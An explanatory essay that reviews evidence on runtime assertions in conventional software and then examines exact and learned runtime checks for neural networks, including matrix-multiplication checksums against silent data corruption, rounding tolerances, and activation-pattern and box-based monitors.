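# What Software Runtime Assertion Checking Teaches About Checking Neural Network Internals in Deployment

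## How well have assertions worked in ordinary software?

An assertion is a condition on a program's state that the programmer expects always to hold and that the program tests as it runs. Textbooks recommended assertions long before anyone measured what they catch. One of the most careful measurements is *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990), an experiment in which 24 graduate students added checks to programs that contained real faults.

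### Twenty-four students and eight programs

The programs were eight versions of a single aerospace application from Knight and Leveson's earlier experiment on independently written software. Three students worked separately on each version. Each student first wrote checks from the specification alone (a statement of what the program should do), then received the code and added any further checks based on it. Students wrote an average of 37 checks each.

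Of these nearly 900 checks, 34 were effective, meaning they raised an alarm because a fault in the program had produced an error. A check can do this only if something goes wrong in the code before it, and most of the code was presumably correct, so nobody can say how many of the other checks would have caught a fault if there had been one. Only 4 of the 34 came from the specification alone. Someone who has never seen the code can't inherit its mistakes, but a specification mostly describes inputs and expected outputs, and it helps to see the intermediate values too when guessing where a calculation might go wrong.

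The students also differed a great deal in how well their checks worked. In *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, Rosenblum (1995) gave this variation as a reason to study which assertions are worth writing.

The students' checks detected 12 of the 20 known faults in the eight programs. They also exposed 6 faults that earlier testing had missed, even though the researchers had run 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs and compared the answers. This technique is called voting, and it assumes that a version that disagrees with the rest is probably wrong. Voting compared only final answers, and a wrong intermediate value often leaves the final answer right, at least on the inputs tried so far. The researchers couldn't have compared intermediate values across versions, because each programmer had broken the problem up differently. The students' checks could test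 these values because each check worked within a single program.

Checks missed errors for fairly mundane reasons. Some students chose a strategy that could not have worked. For instance, a check that a distance is not negative would pass any wrong distance that is positive. Some wrote a reasonable condition but put it in the wrong place. Others computed the expected value by reusing faulty code from the program under test, so the check produced the same wrong value and passed.

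One participant went much further and wrote what was effectively a second program to check the first one's answers. It caught 13 of 80 failures (about 16%), surprisingly few given the work of writing everything twice. This kind of comparison misses any failure in which both programs go wrong in the same way.

There were also false alarms, including some caused by rounding when the program and the check were both right. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A check that recomputes a quantity by another formula and requires exact equality will fail when the two results differ in this way. The usual fix is to allow a small tolerance, though one wide enough to accept every rounding difference may also accept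 a small real error.

Worse, some of the checks introduced new faults into the programs. Checks are code written by the same sort of people who wrote the rest of the program, so they can contain mistakes too, and they can disturb the computation they run in.

### The assertions that found faults for Rosenblum

Rosenblum, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had built a tool called APP that turns specially marked comments in C programs into running checks. APP deals with this danger by rejecting assignments in assertions, along with the operators that add one to a variable or subtract one from it. In C, a single equals sign assigns a value and a double one compares two values, so a programmer who types "n = 0" for "n == 0" inside an assertion sets n to zero instead of testing it. APP cannot catch every change, because an assertion may call a function that changes something. Rosenblum advises against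 such calls except in the rarest circumstances. One exception is an assertion that checks whether a function leaves a piece of text unaltered. It has to copy the text beforehand, which uses memory, and APP releases that memory when the function finishes.

After five years of using APP on systems of around 10,000 to 20,000 lines, Rosenblum sorted the assertions that had been most effective at finding faults into twelve classes. Eight concern a function's interface, meaning what must be true when another part of the program calls it (its preconditions) and what it must provide in return (its postconditions). The other four concern the code inside a function. The examples below are his, put into words.

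| Where | What the assertion constrains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Arguments that must agree with each other | A token labelled "number" begins with a digit |
| Interface | How the result depends on the arguments | The square of an integer square root does not exceed the argument |
| Interface | Changes to shared data | After a deletion, the name is gone from the symbol table |
| Interface | When a call is legitimate | The warning printer runs only if the user switched warnings on |
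| Interface | What must stay unchanged | Deleting a name leaves the text of the name itself intact |
| Interface | Numeric ranges | The end-of-text marker lies within the 80-character buffer |
| Interface | Membership of a fixed set | A token is an identifier, a number or a string |
| Interface | Pointers that must point somewhere | Both arguments of a swap exist |
| Body | The unstated condition of a final "else" | Whatever is left over begins with a quotation mark |
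| Body | The default branch of a multi-way choice | Control never arrives here |
| Body | Related data that must match | An entry with no successor is the tail of the queue |
| Body | A snapshot partway through | One of the two swapped values is already in place |

Most of these are modest. The list leaves out loop invariants, the conditions that must hold on each pass through a loop and that proofs of correctness depend on. Rosenblum found them notoriously hard to construct and not always close to what a programmer has in mind. He also didn't think an assertion had to be complete, because a condition that captures only the most important part of what a function should do can still detect many faults.

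Rosenblum's fault data come from one of these systems, Yeast, a program of roughly 12,000 lines that he wrote with one colleague. His half contained 116 assertions, which made the program 3.7% larger and did not noticeably slow it. After the first release inside AT&T, the two developers found and removed 19 faults, all in how parts of the program interacted. Assertions revealed 8 of them. Assertions of the twelve kinds would have revealed another 6 if anyone had written them. Of the last 5, a separate memory-checking routine caught 2, and APP could not express the checks needed for the other 3, for instance because they required a rule about the order of events.

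The assertions present in the code caught 42% of the faults, and the twelve classes could at best have caught 74%. The second figure is less reliable, because it is easy to say which assertion should have been written once the fault is known. Rosenblum also wrote the tool and the assertions and did the evaluation himself. His colleague wrote the other half of Yeast without assertions, so that half could serve as a control group. It had nine faults, and the half with assertions had ten. The comparison doesn't show that the half with assertions ended up less faulty, but it is weak evidence either way, because the numbers are small and there is no count of the faults that assertions had already removed before release.

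Other researchers have planted faults in programs so that they know how many there are to find. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues review several such experiments in *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*. In one, by Shrestha and Rutherford, the checks built into the Java language found 11% of the planted faults, and assertions found another 53% among the faults those checks had missed. That is a good rate, but the planted faults were small mechanical edits to the program text, and it is uncertain how well they represent the mistakes people make. The same review covers two experiments by Müller, Typke and Hagner, again with graduate students. Assertions reduced the effort of extending existing code, increased the effort of writing new code, and made the programs slightly more reliable, but the samples were too small to support firm conclusions.

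### Does code with more assertions have fewer faults?

Experiments with students and planted faults leave open whether assertions make a difference in large programs that people use. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006) studied two Microsoft components whose developers used assertions systematically, in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*. Files with a higher density of assertions had a lower density of faults, and the difference was statistically significant. Assertions had also found a large percentage of the faults in the components' bug database. This second result is arguably the stronger evidence, because it measures detections directly.

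In 2015 Casalnuovo and colleagues studied the density question on a much larger scale. They started with the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub and kept the 69 in which developers had added at least ten assertions, about 35 million lines of code in total. For each function, they counted the assertions added over the years and the apparent bug fixes, which they identified by words such as "fix" or "defect" in the developers' notes. They controlled for the function's length and how many developers had worked on it, because both are associated with more bugs.

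The statistical model had two parts. The first modeled whether a method had ever needed a bug fix. The second modeled how many fixes a method had needed, using only the 14,432 methods with at least one assertion and at least one bug fix. In the first part, methods with more assertions were less likely to have needed a fix, and the link was highly significant. In the second, the number of assertions had almost no link to the number of fixes. Casalnuovo and colleagues concluded that the first assertion in a method matters and later ones hardly do. Their model doesn't really support this, because its two parts are divided by whether a method had any bugs, not by whether it had any assertions.

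The effect was tiny in any case. Assertions accounted for 884 of about 1.12 million units of deviance, a measure of the variation a model leaves unexplained, while the number of developers accounted for 96,512. The paper's text gives the share for assertions as 1%, but its own figures work out to about 0.08%.

Then the same group found a mistake in their tool. Git, which stores the history of these projects, labels each change with the nearest line above it that looks like the start of a function. A newly added function is therefore labeled with the name of the function before it, and a newly added file gets no label. The original study relied on these labels, so it assigned some assertions and bug fixes to the wrong functions. In *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues wrote a better parser, improved the recognition of bug fixes, and reran the analysis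 on the same 69 projects. This time, functions with more assertions had slightly more bugs rather than fewer, but the group called the difference too small to be meaningful and concluded that there was no evidence of an effect on defects in general.

Kochhar and Lo (2017), in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, had meanwhile found a small favourable link in 185 Java projects of the Apache Foundation. Their data collection used the same Git command as the original study, however, and so probably has the same trouble with function names. Side by side, the three analyses look like this:

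| Analysis | Code | Odds of ever needing a bug fix, per assertion | Number of bug fixes, per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casalnuovo and colleagues, original | 69 C and C++ projects | 7.6% lower | 1.4% lower |
| Casalnuovo and colleagues, corrected | the same 69 projects | 3.3% higher | 4.9% higher |
| Kochhar and Lo | 185 Java projects | 3.2% lower | 1.3% lower |

*Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code*, a fourth study, by Counsell, Hall and colleagues, examined the test code of two commercial telecoms systems. It found hardly any difference in defectiveness between methods with and without assertions. In one system, 8.69% of methods with assertions were defective, against 8.74% of those without, and in the other the figures were 13.78% and 11.23%. The study is less relevant here than its title suggests, because assertions in test code compare the outcome of a test with the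 expected one and do not guard a program in use.

Even a large and stable correlation would not show that assertions prevent faults. The people who add assertions to a function tend to have written more of it and worked on it longer, a finding that survived the correction. If these people write better code, functions with assertions may have fewer faults because of who wrote them. Other influences can make assertions look less effective than they are. Casalnuovo and colleagues read through 96 bug fixes in Linux and the database MySQL that had come with new assertions. In 48 of them, they could see that the developer had added the assertion to support the fix, so the bug led to the assertion. Also, when an assertion exposes a fault and somebody fixes it, the number of bug fixes goes up, which makes that number a poor measure of whether assertions work.

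An assertion count also gives trivial checks the same weight as demanding ones. Null checks, which test only that a value exists, are among the most common assertions, and a project can easily raise its assertion density by adding more of them.

### Claims that a new experiment could refute

**Internal state reveals faults that outputs hide.** A test of this claim would run internal checks and an output comparison on the same inputs and count the faults that only the internal checks find. If there are hardly any, the claim is wrong. The best evidence for it is the six faults that voting missed, but they come from versions of one program. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis from the University of California, Irvine, adds some support from a wider comparison. It applied voting, run-time assertions, testing, code reading and static analysis (examining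 a program without running it) to independently written versions of one program. Most of the faults it found were detected by only one technique, and which technique that was varied from fault to fault. This suggests that internal checks should be used alongside output tests and can't replace them.

**Adding more assertions of the same kind should soon bring little benefit**, though a different kind may still find something. The experiments so far are consistent with this. Kochhar and Lo describe work by Briand and colleagues in which assertions detected 75 to 80% of errors. A finer-grained set detected another 10%, but the effort might not have been justified. Baudry and colleagues found that extra assertions helped narrow down the source of a fault only up to a point, and that the assertions' quality mattered more. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) draws on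 more than 2.5 million programs submitted to an online programming competition. Run-time checks lowered the probability of failure, but much less, and far less consistently, than running two independently written programs together. Luck was part of the problem, because whether a check matched the mistakes programmers had actually made was, in van der Meulen's words, "fairly random".

**Placement matters.** One can test this by moving the same condition to different points in the program and seeing whether it detects different faults. Rosenblum saw no clear link in Yeast between where a fault was and where the assertion that exposed it was, so putting checks where faults seem most likely may not be the best strategy. Detection seems to depend on whether the damaged value reaches the check while the damage still shows. Voas and Miller developed a method based on this idea. They deliberately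 altered programs, looked for regions where a bad internal state tended not to reach the output, and put assertions there.

**Checks need testing too.** Developers can measure at least three error rates before relying on a set of checks: how often the checks raise an alarm on a correct run, how often they miss a planted fault, and how often the program fails with them but succeeds without them. The evidence on the third rate conflicts. Leveson and colleagues' students introduced new faults when adding checks to their programs, whereas van der Meulen measured only a negligible harmful effect in competition programs, whose small size may explain the difference. Developers can easily measure this rate for a particular system by running it with and without its checks on the same inputs and comparing the results.

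## Which internal properties of a network can be checked exactly?

Rosenblum could assert that a token labeled "number" begins with a digit because he had decided what a token was. Nobody makes such decisions about the values inside a neural network. A network is a chain of layers, and a typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights (numbers set during training) and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. Any meaning they have emerges from training and is hard to work out. But an ordinary program does the arithmetic, so a programmer can write assertions about it without knowing what any activation means.

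### Invalid numbers, shapes and weights

The simplest assertion is that every activation is a finite number, not infinity or "not a number", the special value that results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Nearly every calculation that takes in a "not a number" also produces one, so a single bad value can spread through the whole network. During training it can spread further, because many processors pool their results at each step. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance that this can abruptly halt a training run.

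The test is exact and takes little compute, but it is easy to write incorrectly. "Not a number" is never greater than a limit, so a check that raises an alarm when an error exceeds a limit will not raise one for "not a number", even though it is an obvious error. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) reports a mistake of this kind in the study's own analysis code, which had lowered some detection rates by up to 14 percentage points.

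Shapes are just as easy to test. The design of a network fixes the dimensions of every matrix in it, and software normally raises an error when code tries to multiply matrices whose dimensions don't fit. But many numerical libraries will add a row of three numbers to a column of three and return a three-by-three grid, which is rarely what the programmer wanted, so an explicit assertion about the shape is still useful. The assertion won't detect a swap between two matrices of the same size.

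An operator can check a network's weights by computing a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does, and comparing it with the hash of the weights the developer released. A match shows that the weights were intact when the operator computed the hash, but they can still change afterwards. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes the same gap in a check on the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for the text so far. The check runs when the main processor schedules a request, so it misses a bit that flips between then and when the graphics chip reads the data. The maintainers of the serving software, vLLM, declined the proposed patch because they did not find the threat plausible in current deployments.

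### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in a language model, and Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, showed how to check it without repeating it. Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. Their product AB is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its columns add up to (62, 72). A second route to these two numbers never touches the product. Add up the columns of A, which gives the row (4, 6), and multiply that row by B:

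4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The two routes agree for any matrices. The entry of AB in row i and column j is the sum, over all k, of a(i,k) × b(k,j). Adding up column j means summing over i as well. Since b(k,j) does not depend on i, one can add up the a(i,k) first and multiply afterwards:

Σᵢ Σₖ a(i,k) b(k,j) = Σₖ (Σᵢ a(i,k)) b(k,j)

Suppose a hardware error turns the 22 into 30. The columns of the product now add up to (62, 80), but the second route still gives (62, 72), so an entry in the second column is 8 too large. The same method works on rows. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 41 and 93, but the rows of the damaged product add up to 49 and 93. The error must be in the first row and second column, and subtracting 8 restores the 22.

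Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the standard method takes n³ multiplications, whereas the column check takes n² multiplications and about 3n² additions. With n = 4,096, a common size in language models, that is about 69 billion multiplications for the product and 17 million for the check. The measured slowdown is considerably larger than this ratio suggests, partly because a check that runs after the multiplication has to fetch the matrices from memory again. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown of about 6 to 13% in three language models.

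The students in the 1990 experiment sometimes computed the expected value with the faulty code itself. A checksum avoids this mistake, but it uses the same inputs as the multiplication. If the 2 in A had already changed to a 7, both calculations would give (97, 112) and the check would pass.

Errors can also cancel out, as in [[20, 21], [42, 51]], where every entry of the product is wrong but every row and column has the right sum. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) addresses this by weighting each column differently, using random numbers that the program draws after the multiplication. With weights of 1 and 3, for example, the first row should give 19 + 3 × 22 = 85, but the corrupted row gives 20 + 3 × 21 = 83. The full method misses a corrupted product with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁴¹.

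This guarantee depends on integer arithmetic, which some operators use to make models smaller and faster. Integer arithmetic doesn't need rounding, so the two routes must give exactly the same result. The method caught every fault that Napolean and colleagues injected, across seven kinds of fault and four matrix sizes. It also reduced the throughput of a medical language model by 30%.

### Why a multiplication would go wrong

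Chips sometimes return a wrong result, such as an incorrect product, without signaling an error. This is called silent data corruption. Radiation can flip a bit, and a manufacturing defect or aging can make a chip err only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. Error-correcting codes protect data in memory but not the circuits that do the arithmetic. Any one chip rarely errs, but training a large model takes thousands of them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated it occurred every week or two during the training of Gemini.

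Ma and colleagues got access to 15 machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines then produced bit-identical results, so any difference within a pair came from corruption. During initial training, the loss (the usual measure of progress) was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy machines, but the difference between the models' weights grew steadily. This is more evidence that internal values can reveal faults that an overall measure does not show.

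The drift often did little harm. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the resulting model got every test question wrong.

Corruption also matters when a finished model is in use. Napolean and colleagues tested a medical model and found that flipping one high-order bit in a running sum changed the text of 85% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. Some of the changed answers may still have been correct, and flipping high-order bits does the most damage. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits at random positions, most of the faults did not change the output.

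### From equality to a tolerance

Most language models use floating-point numbers, so the checksum has the same rounding problem that caused false alarms in the 1990 experiment. The two ways of computing the checksum add numbers in different orders, so their results rarely agree exactly. Huang and Abraham had already recommended a small tolerance and warned of false alarms, but they left the choice of tolerance to others.

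The classical rule multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the relative rounding error of the number format, and its proof requires this product to be at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, the product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic, which is within the limit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is popular for neural networks and keeps only two or three significant digits, the product is about 32, so the rule guarantees nothing.

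Khosla therefore measured the rounding differences in 20,000 multiplications without injected faults, fitted a curve to the largest differences, and extrapolated to a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. For the random matrices in the test, this threshold is an error of about 13 in the sum of a row whose typical entry is about 21.

This explains which faults the check can catch. A bfloat16 number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The table shows what one flipped bit does to an entry of 21 and how often Khosla's check caught that kind of flip in 200 attempts.

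| Bit flipped | What 21 becomes | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −21 | 156 |
| Upper half of the exponent | Almost 0, or more than a million | 166 |
| Lower half of the exponent | 5.25, 10.5, 336 or 5,376 | 138 |
| Upper part of the mantissa | 17, 20, 23 or 29 | 10 |
| Lower part of the mantissa | 21.125, 21.25 or 21.5 | 0 |

Before collecting any data, Khosla set a target of catching 90% of exponent flips, but the check caught 76%. Even with two or four low mantissa bits flipped at once, the check missed all 600 samples. A lower threshold would catch some of the smaller errors but also raise more false alarms. Ignoring small errors is not entirely safe, at least in training, where *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some large errors fade while others bias every later update.

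*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) sets the threshold with a formula based on the average, largest and smallest values in the matrices. It produced no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration and made the protected multiplication take about 12% longer on average. Gao and colleagues also report catching every flip in the upper half of the exponent, where Khosla caught 83%. The difference may come from the direction of the flips. The paper describes injecting flips in both directions, but for products near 1,000 its results are blank for exactly the two exponent bits that are 1 in every such number. This suggests that the published rates cover only flips from 0 to 1, which make a number far larger. A flip from 1 to 0 can reduce 21 to almost nothing, and the resulting error of about 21 is much easier to miss.

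The results on actually faulty hardware are worse. Ma and colleagues ran a checksum with the classical tolerance in 32-bit arithmetic on their 15 faulty machines, and it flagged errors frequently on only one. The errors may have been too small to detect or may have occurred outside the multiplications. The check also slowed the machines down, which may have made them err less often. The miss rate can't be calculated because they counted the actual errors in separate runs at a different precision. In bfloat16, the same check raised false alarms on healthy machines.

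Injected faults, like those planted in ordinary programs, may not resemble real ones. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that single flipped bits are a minority of the faults that arise in a graphics chip's logic gates.

### The same request, different numbers

Rounding also makes a network's activations depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to batching. A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives identical results. But servers process requests from different users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. This changes the order of addition, and so the rounding. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals. A user who sends the same request twice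 can therefore get different activations and sometimes a different answer.

A checksum compares two ways of computing the same value within one run, so it doesn't need two runs to agree. But its tolerance has to suit every batch size and type of chip in use, and Khosla warns against reusing a threshold from one kind of hardware on another. Batching is a bigger problem for a check that repeats a request and compares the results, because it can make the results differ even when nothing is wrong.

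Developers can remove this source of variation by writing the operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building such operations into a widely used serving program. As *DiFR* (2025) notes, someone with the same model, software and type of chip can then rerun a request and require the results to match exactly. Many deployments mix chips and software, so comparisons there still need a tolerance.

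### Checking only whether a value is possible

A check that needs less computation skips the second route and tests only whether each result is possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an entry of a matrix product can't be larger than the length of its row in A times the length of its column in B, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. In the example above, the row (1, 2) has length 2.24 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so the entry can be at most 22.4. The check therefore accepts the correct value of 22 and rejects the corrupted value of 30. To save memory, Altenbernd and colleagues used a single limit for the whole product, based on the longest row and the longest column. In this example that limit is 5 × 10 = 50, so the check would miss the corrupted value.

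In four language models, this loose limit caught 99% as many faults as a checksum with Gao and colleagues' tolerance, slowed the models by less than 5%, and raised no false alarms. It probably nearly matched the checksum because the checksum's tolerance was also loose, so both checks caught mainly the huge errors. The limit caught only 55% as many faults as the checksum in a fifth model's router, a small layer that chooses which parts of the network process each word. A router's choice depends on which of its outputs is largest, and a small error can change that.

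Developers can also save time by protecting only some layers. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three language models on 13 tasks and found that layers whose output is shorter than their input tend to amplify errors, while layers whose output is longer tend to dampen them. They suggest putting checksums only on layers whose output isn't longer than their input. Faults also did more harm while the model was reading the prompt and producing its first token, or piece of text, so they propose generating that token twice and comparing the results.

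Range restriction is halfway between these arithmetic checks and checks that rely on what a network has learned. In its early form, which researchers developed mainly for image networks, a developer runs the network on sample inputs and records the largest activation in each layer. In use, the program cuts any larger value down to that limit or replaces it with zero, so a flipped exponent bit does less damage. But no theorem says that a correct activation must stay within the recorded range. An unusual input may produce a larger one, and the safeguard then corrupts a correct value. (The same ranges can serve as a sign of unfamiliar input, which is a different use.)

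Some ranges follow from the mathematics. In attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different words, the model turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. It usually starts by subtracting the largest score from every score and taking the exponentials of the results. The largest exponential is then exactly 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of n of them must lie between 1 and n. *FT-Transformer* (2025) combines restrictions on values in this part of attention with checksums on the multiplications, with an average overhead of 13.9%.

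*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) instead covers the whole of attention with one checksum. Attention uses its weights to average a set of vectors, and the method appends to each vector the sum of its entries. Averaging (1, 2, **3**) and (5, 7, **12**) with weights of ¼ and ¾ gives (4, 5.75, **9.75**), where the last entry is still the sum of the other two. In a simulated chip, the check increased power use by about 1.5%. Of 10,000 injected faults, it caught 97 to 99%, depending on the model. Another 0.6 to 2.7% hit the checking circuit and caused false alarms.

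These detection rates are surprisingly high. The extra entry equals the sum of the others whatever the weights are, so the check should miss a fault that corrupts the weights before the averaging. The researchers also injected faults into the storage that feeds the weights, yet they report hardly any misses.

These checks work because somebody has specified the operation. A and B have only one correct product, and a checksum can test for it without anyone knowing what the numbers represent. Nobody has a comparable formula for what the whole network should output. If a medical model has learned the wrong dose of a drug, the checks will still pass as long as every multiplication is correct.

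## Can invariants be learned from activations, as they are from program traces?

Most code comes without written assertions, so programmers who inherit it have to work out which conditions it relies on. Daikon, a tool from MIT, guesses these conditions, known as invariants, from recordings of the program running. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) explains how.

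### Guessing conditions from recorded runs

A programmer runs the program on a set of test inputs while Daikon records the variables at the start and end of each function. Daikon has 75 kinds of candidate condition, such as "x is never zero", "x lies between a and b" and "y = ax + b". It discards every candidate that a recorded value contradicts. Some of the remaining candidates may have held by chance, so Daikon estimates how likely each would be to hold if the values were random, and reports only those whose probability is below a limit set by the user.

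Suppose a variable is equally likely to take any of ten values, including zero. The chance that it avoids zero in five runs is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so five runs without a zero are weak evidence that the variable is never zero. The chance that it avoids zero in 100 runs is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the absence of zeros.

But a pattern might hold only because of the tests that were run. One of Ernst and colleagues' examples is a Java class that stores a stack in an array of fixed size (in a stack, the last item added is the first removed). Daikon correctly found that the index of the top item always lay between −1, for an empty stack, and the last position in the array. It also found that no item on the stack was ever null (an empty reference), but this was true only because the test program never put a null there, though the class allows it. Running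 the same tests a thousand more times would only make this false invariant look more certain, because the chance calculation guards against coincidence but not against one-sided tests. This is why Daikon's output is called a set of likely invariants.

A programmer who knows what a stack is can tell these two conditions apart and can see from the false one which test is missing. Verifiers can also help. In experiments on Java programs, a static checker could prove more than 95% of the conditions that Daikon reported. The rate is probably so high because when a condition always holds in a program, some line of code usually enforces it.

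Learned invariants have also protected software in use. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, a system that used Daikon to learn conditions on the memory and registers of the Firefox browser. Two separate monitors detected failures, one watching for writes outside a block of memory and the other for illegal jumps in the program's flow. ClearView checked the learned conditions only after a monitor had stopped Firefox. It looked near the point of failure for conditions that held in normal runs and broke in failed ones. It then tried patches that forced such a condition to hold, and dropped those that didn't help.

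A hired team attacked ClearView with ten exploits. ClearView blocked all ten and produced successful patches for seven, and the team never got it to apply a patch when there was no attack. An accidental invariant could do little damage in this design, because ClearView used invariants only after a separate component had detected a failure.

### Storing which neurons are on

Daikon's method needs only recorded numbers, so it can be applied to activations too. But the conditions it infers are harder to confirm for activations than for programs, because nobody can tell by looking at "neuron 131 stays below 4.2" whether it is a rule or an accident of the test inputs, and usually no line of code enforces it. Code does enforce some conditions, such as that the output of a ReLU (a common operation that replaces negative values with zero) is never negative, but a programmer could have written these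 down without any recordings.

The ReLU suggests a simple candidate, and *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) was an early paper to use it. A neuron is "on" if its value after the ReLU is positive and "off" if it is zero, so a layer of five neurons might produce the pattern 10110. After training an image classifier, Cheng and colleagues ran all the training images through it again and, for each class, stored the patterns of the images the network had classified correctly. In use, the monitor looks up the stored patterns for the class the network chooses and gives a warning if the new pattern is not among them.

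Requiring an exact match is strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns within a certain Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ, so 10110 and 10010 are at distance 1. In a layer of 40 neurons, there are 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns within distance 2 of each stored pattern, including the stored pattern itself.

The table shows the effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST and gets 1.19% of new images wrong. Cheng and colleagues report the first two columns of results, and the other two can be calculated from those and the error rate.

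| Distance allowed | Images with a warning | Warnings where the answer was wrong | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasize that at distance 2 the monitor gives very few warnings, and that almost a third of them point to a real mistake. But at that distance it also misses 84% of the mistakes.

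They also tested a network that reads German traffic signs, monitoring only the stop sign. The monitor gave a warning for 33% of the images with exact matching and 4.6% at distance 3. The network had misread just over half of the images in that 4.6%. The share of mistakes the monitor caught can't be calculated, because the published error rate covers all 43 kinds of sign.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor should be easier to certify than a statistical one, because it warns only when a pattern is absent from the stored set. A warning therefore proves that the pattern is new, but it is only statistical evidence that the answer is wrong.

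### Boxes around activations

On/off patterns treat 0.01 and 100 as the same. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records the smallest and largest values that each neuron took for each class. This is Daikon's "x lies between a and b", applied to every neuron in a layer. In a two-neuron example from the paper, the training inputs of one class gave (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box for this class runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. An input that gives (0.03, 0.35) is inside the box, and one that gives (0.30, 0.45) is outside.

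The box also contains the corner (0.04, 0.39), although no training input came close to having both values. To reduce such empty space, Henzinger and colleagues first divide each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. They also tried shapes that constrain pairs of neurons and therefore fit more tightly. Plain boxes on four layers detected more and raised fewer false alarms than the tighter shapes on one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

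To test the boxes, they trained networks on some of the classes in an image collection and then ran them on all of the classes. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 can only classify a 7 as one of those five, and the monitor should reject that classification. The paper shows detection rates for four image collections as bar charts, without exact figures. It also reports that extending the boxes to cover the test images of the known classes eliminated false alarms with hardly any loss of detection. The false alarms had to vanish, because the monitor never rejects an image that its boxes cover.

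It is possible to work out how often a box will reject an ordinary input. Take n calibration inputs, which serve only to record the range, and one new input from the same source. Assume that these n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new input is then no more likely than any of the others to give a neuron its largest value, so it exceeds the observed maximum with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). The same holds for the minimum, which gives

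P(outside the range of one neuron) ≤ 2/(n + 1).

With 10,000 calibration inputs, this is about 0.02%. But a layer may have 512 neurons, and the box rejects an input if even one of them is out of range. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. So

P(outside the box) ≤ 512 × 2/10,001 ≈ 10%.

A monitor that rarely raises a false alarm on any single neuron may thus still reject up to one ordinary input in ten. The true rate would be 9.7% if the neurons varied independently and there were no ties, and could be as low as 0.02% if the neurons all rose and fell together. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% would take about a million calibration inputs. The problem is worse for a language model, which computes new activations for every token, so the box could raise a false alarm at any of the hundreds of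 tokens in a long answer.

The calculation also needs calibration inputs that the network was not trained on. Henzinger and colleagues built their boxes from training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, their networks correctly classified 99% of the training images but only 71 to 95% of the test images. With such different accuracy, the activations may well differ between the two sets too, so the bound doesn't apply.

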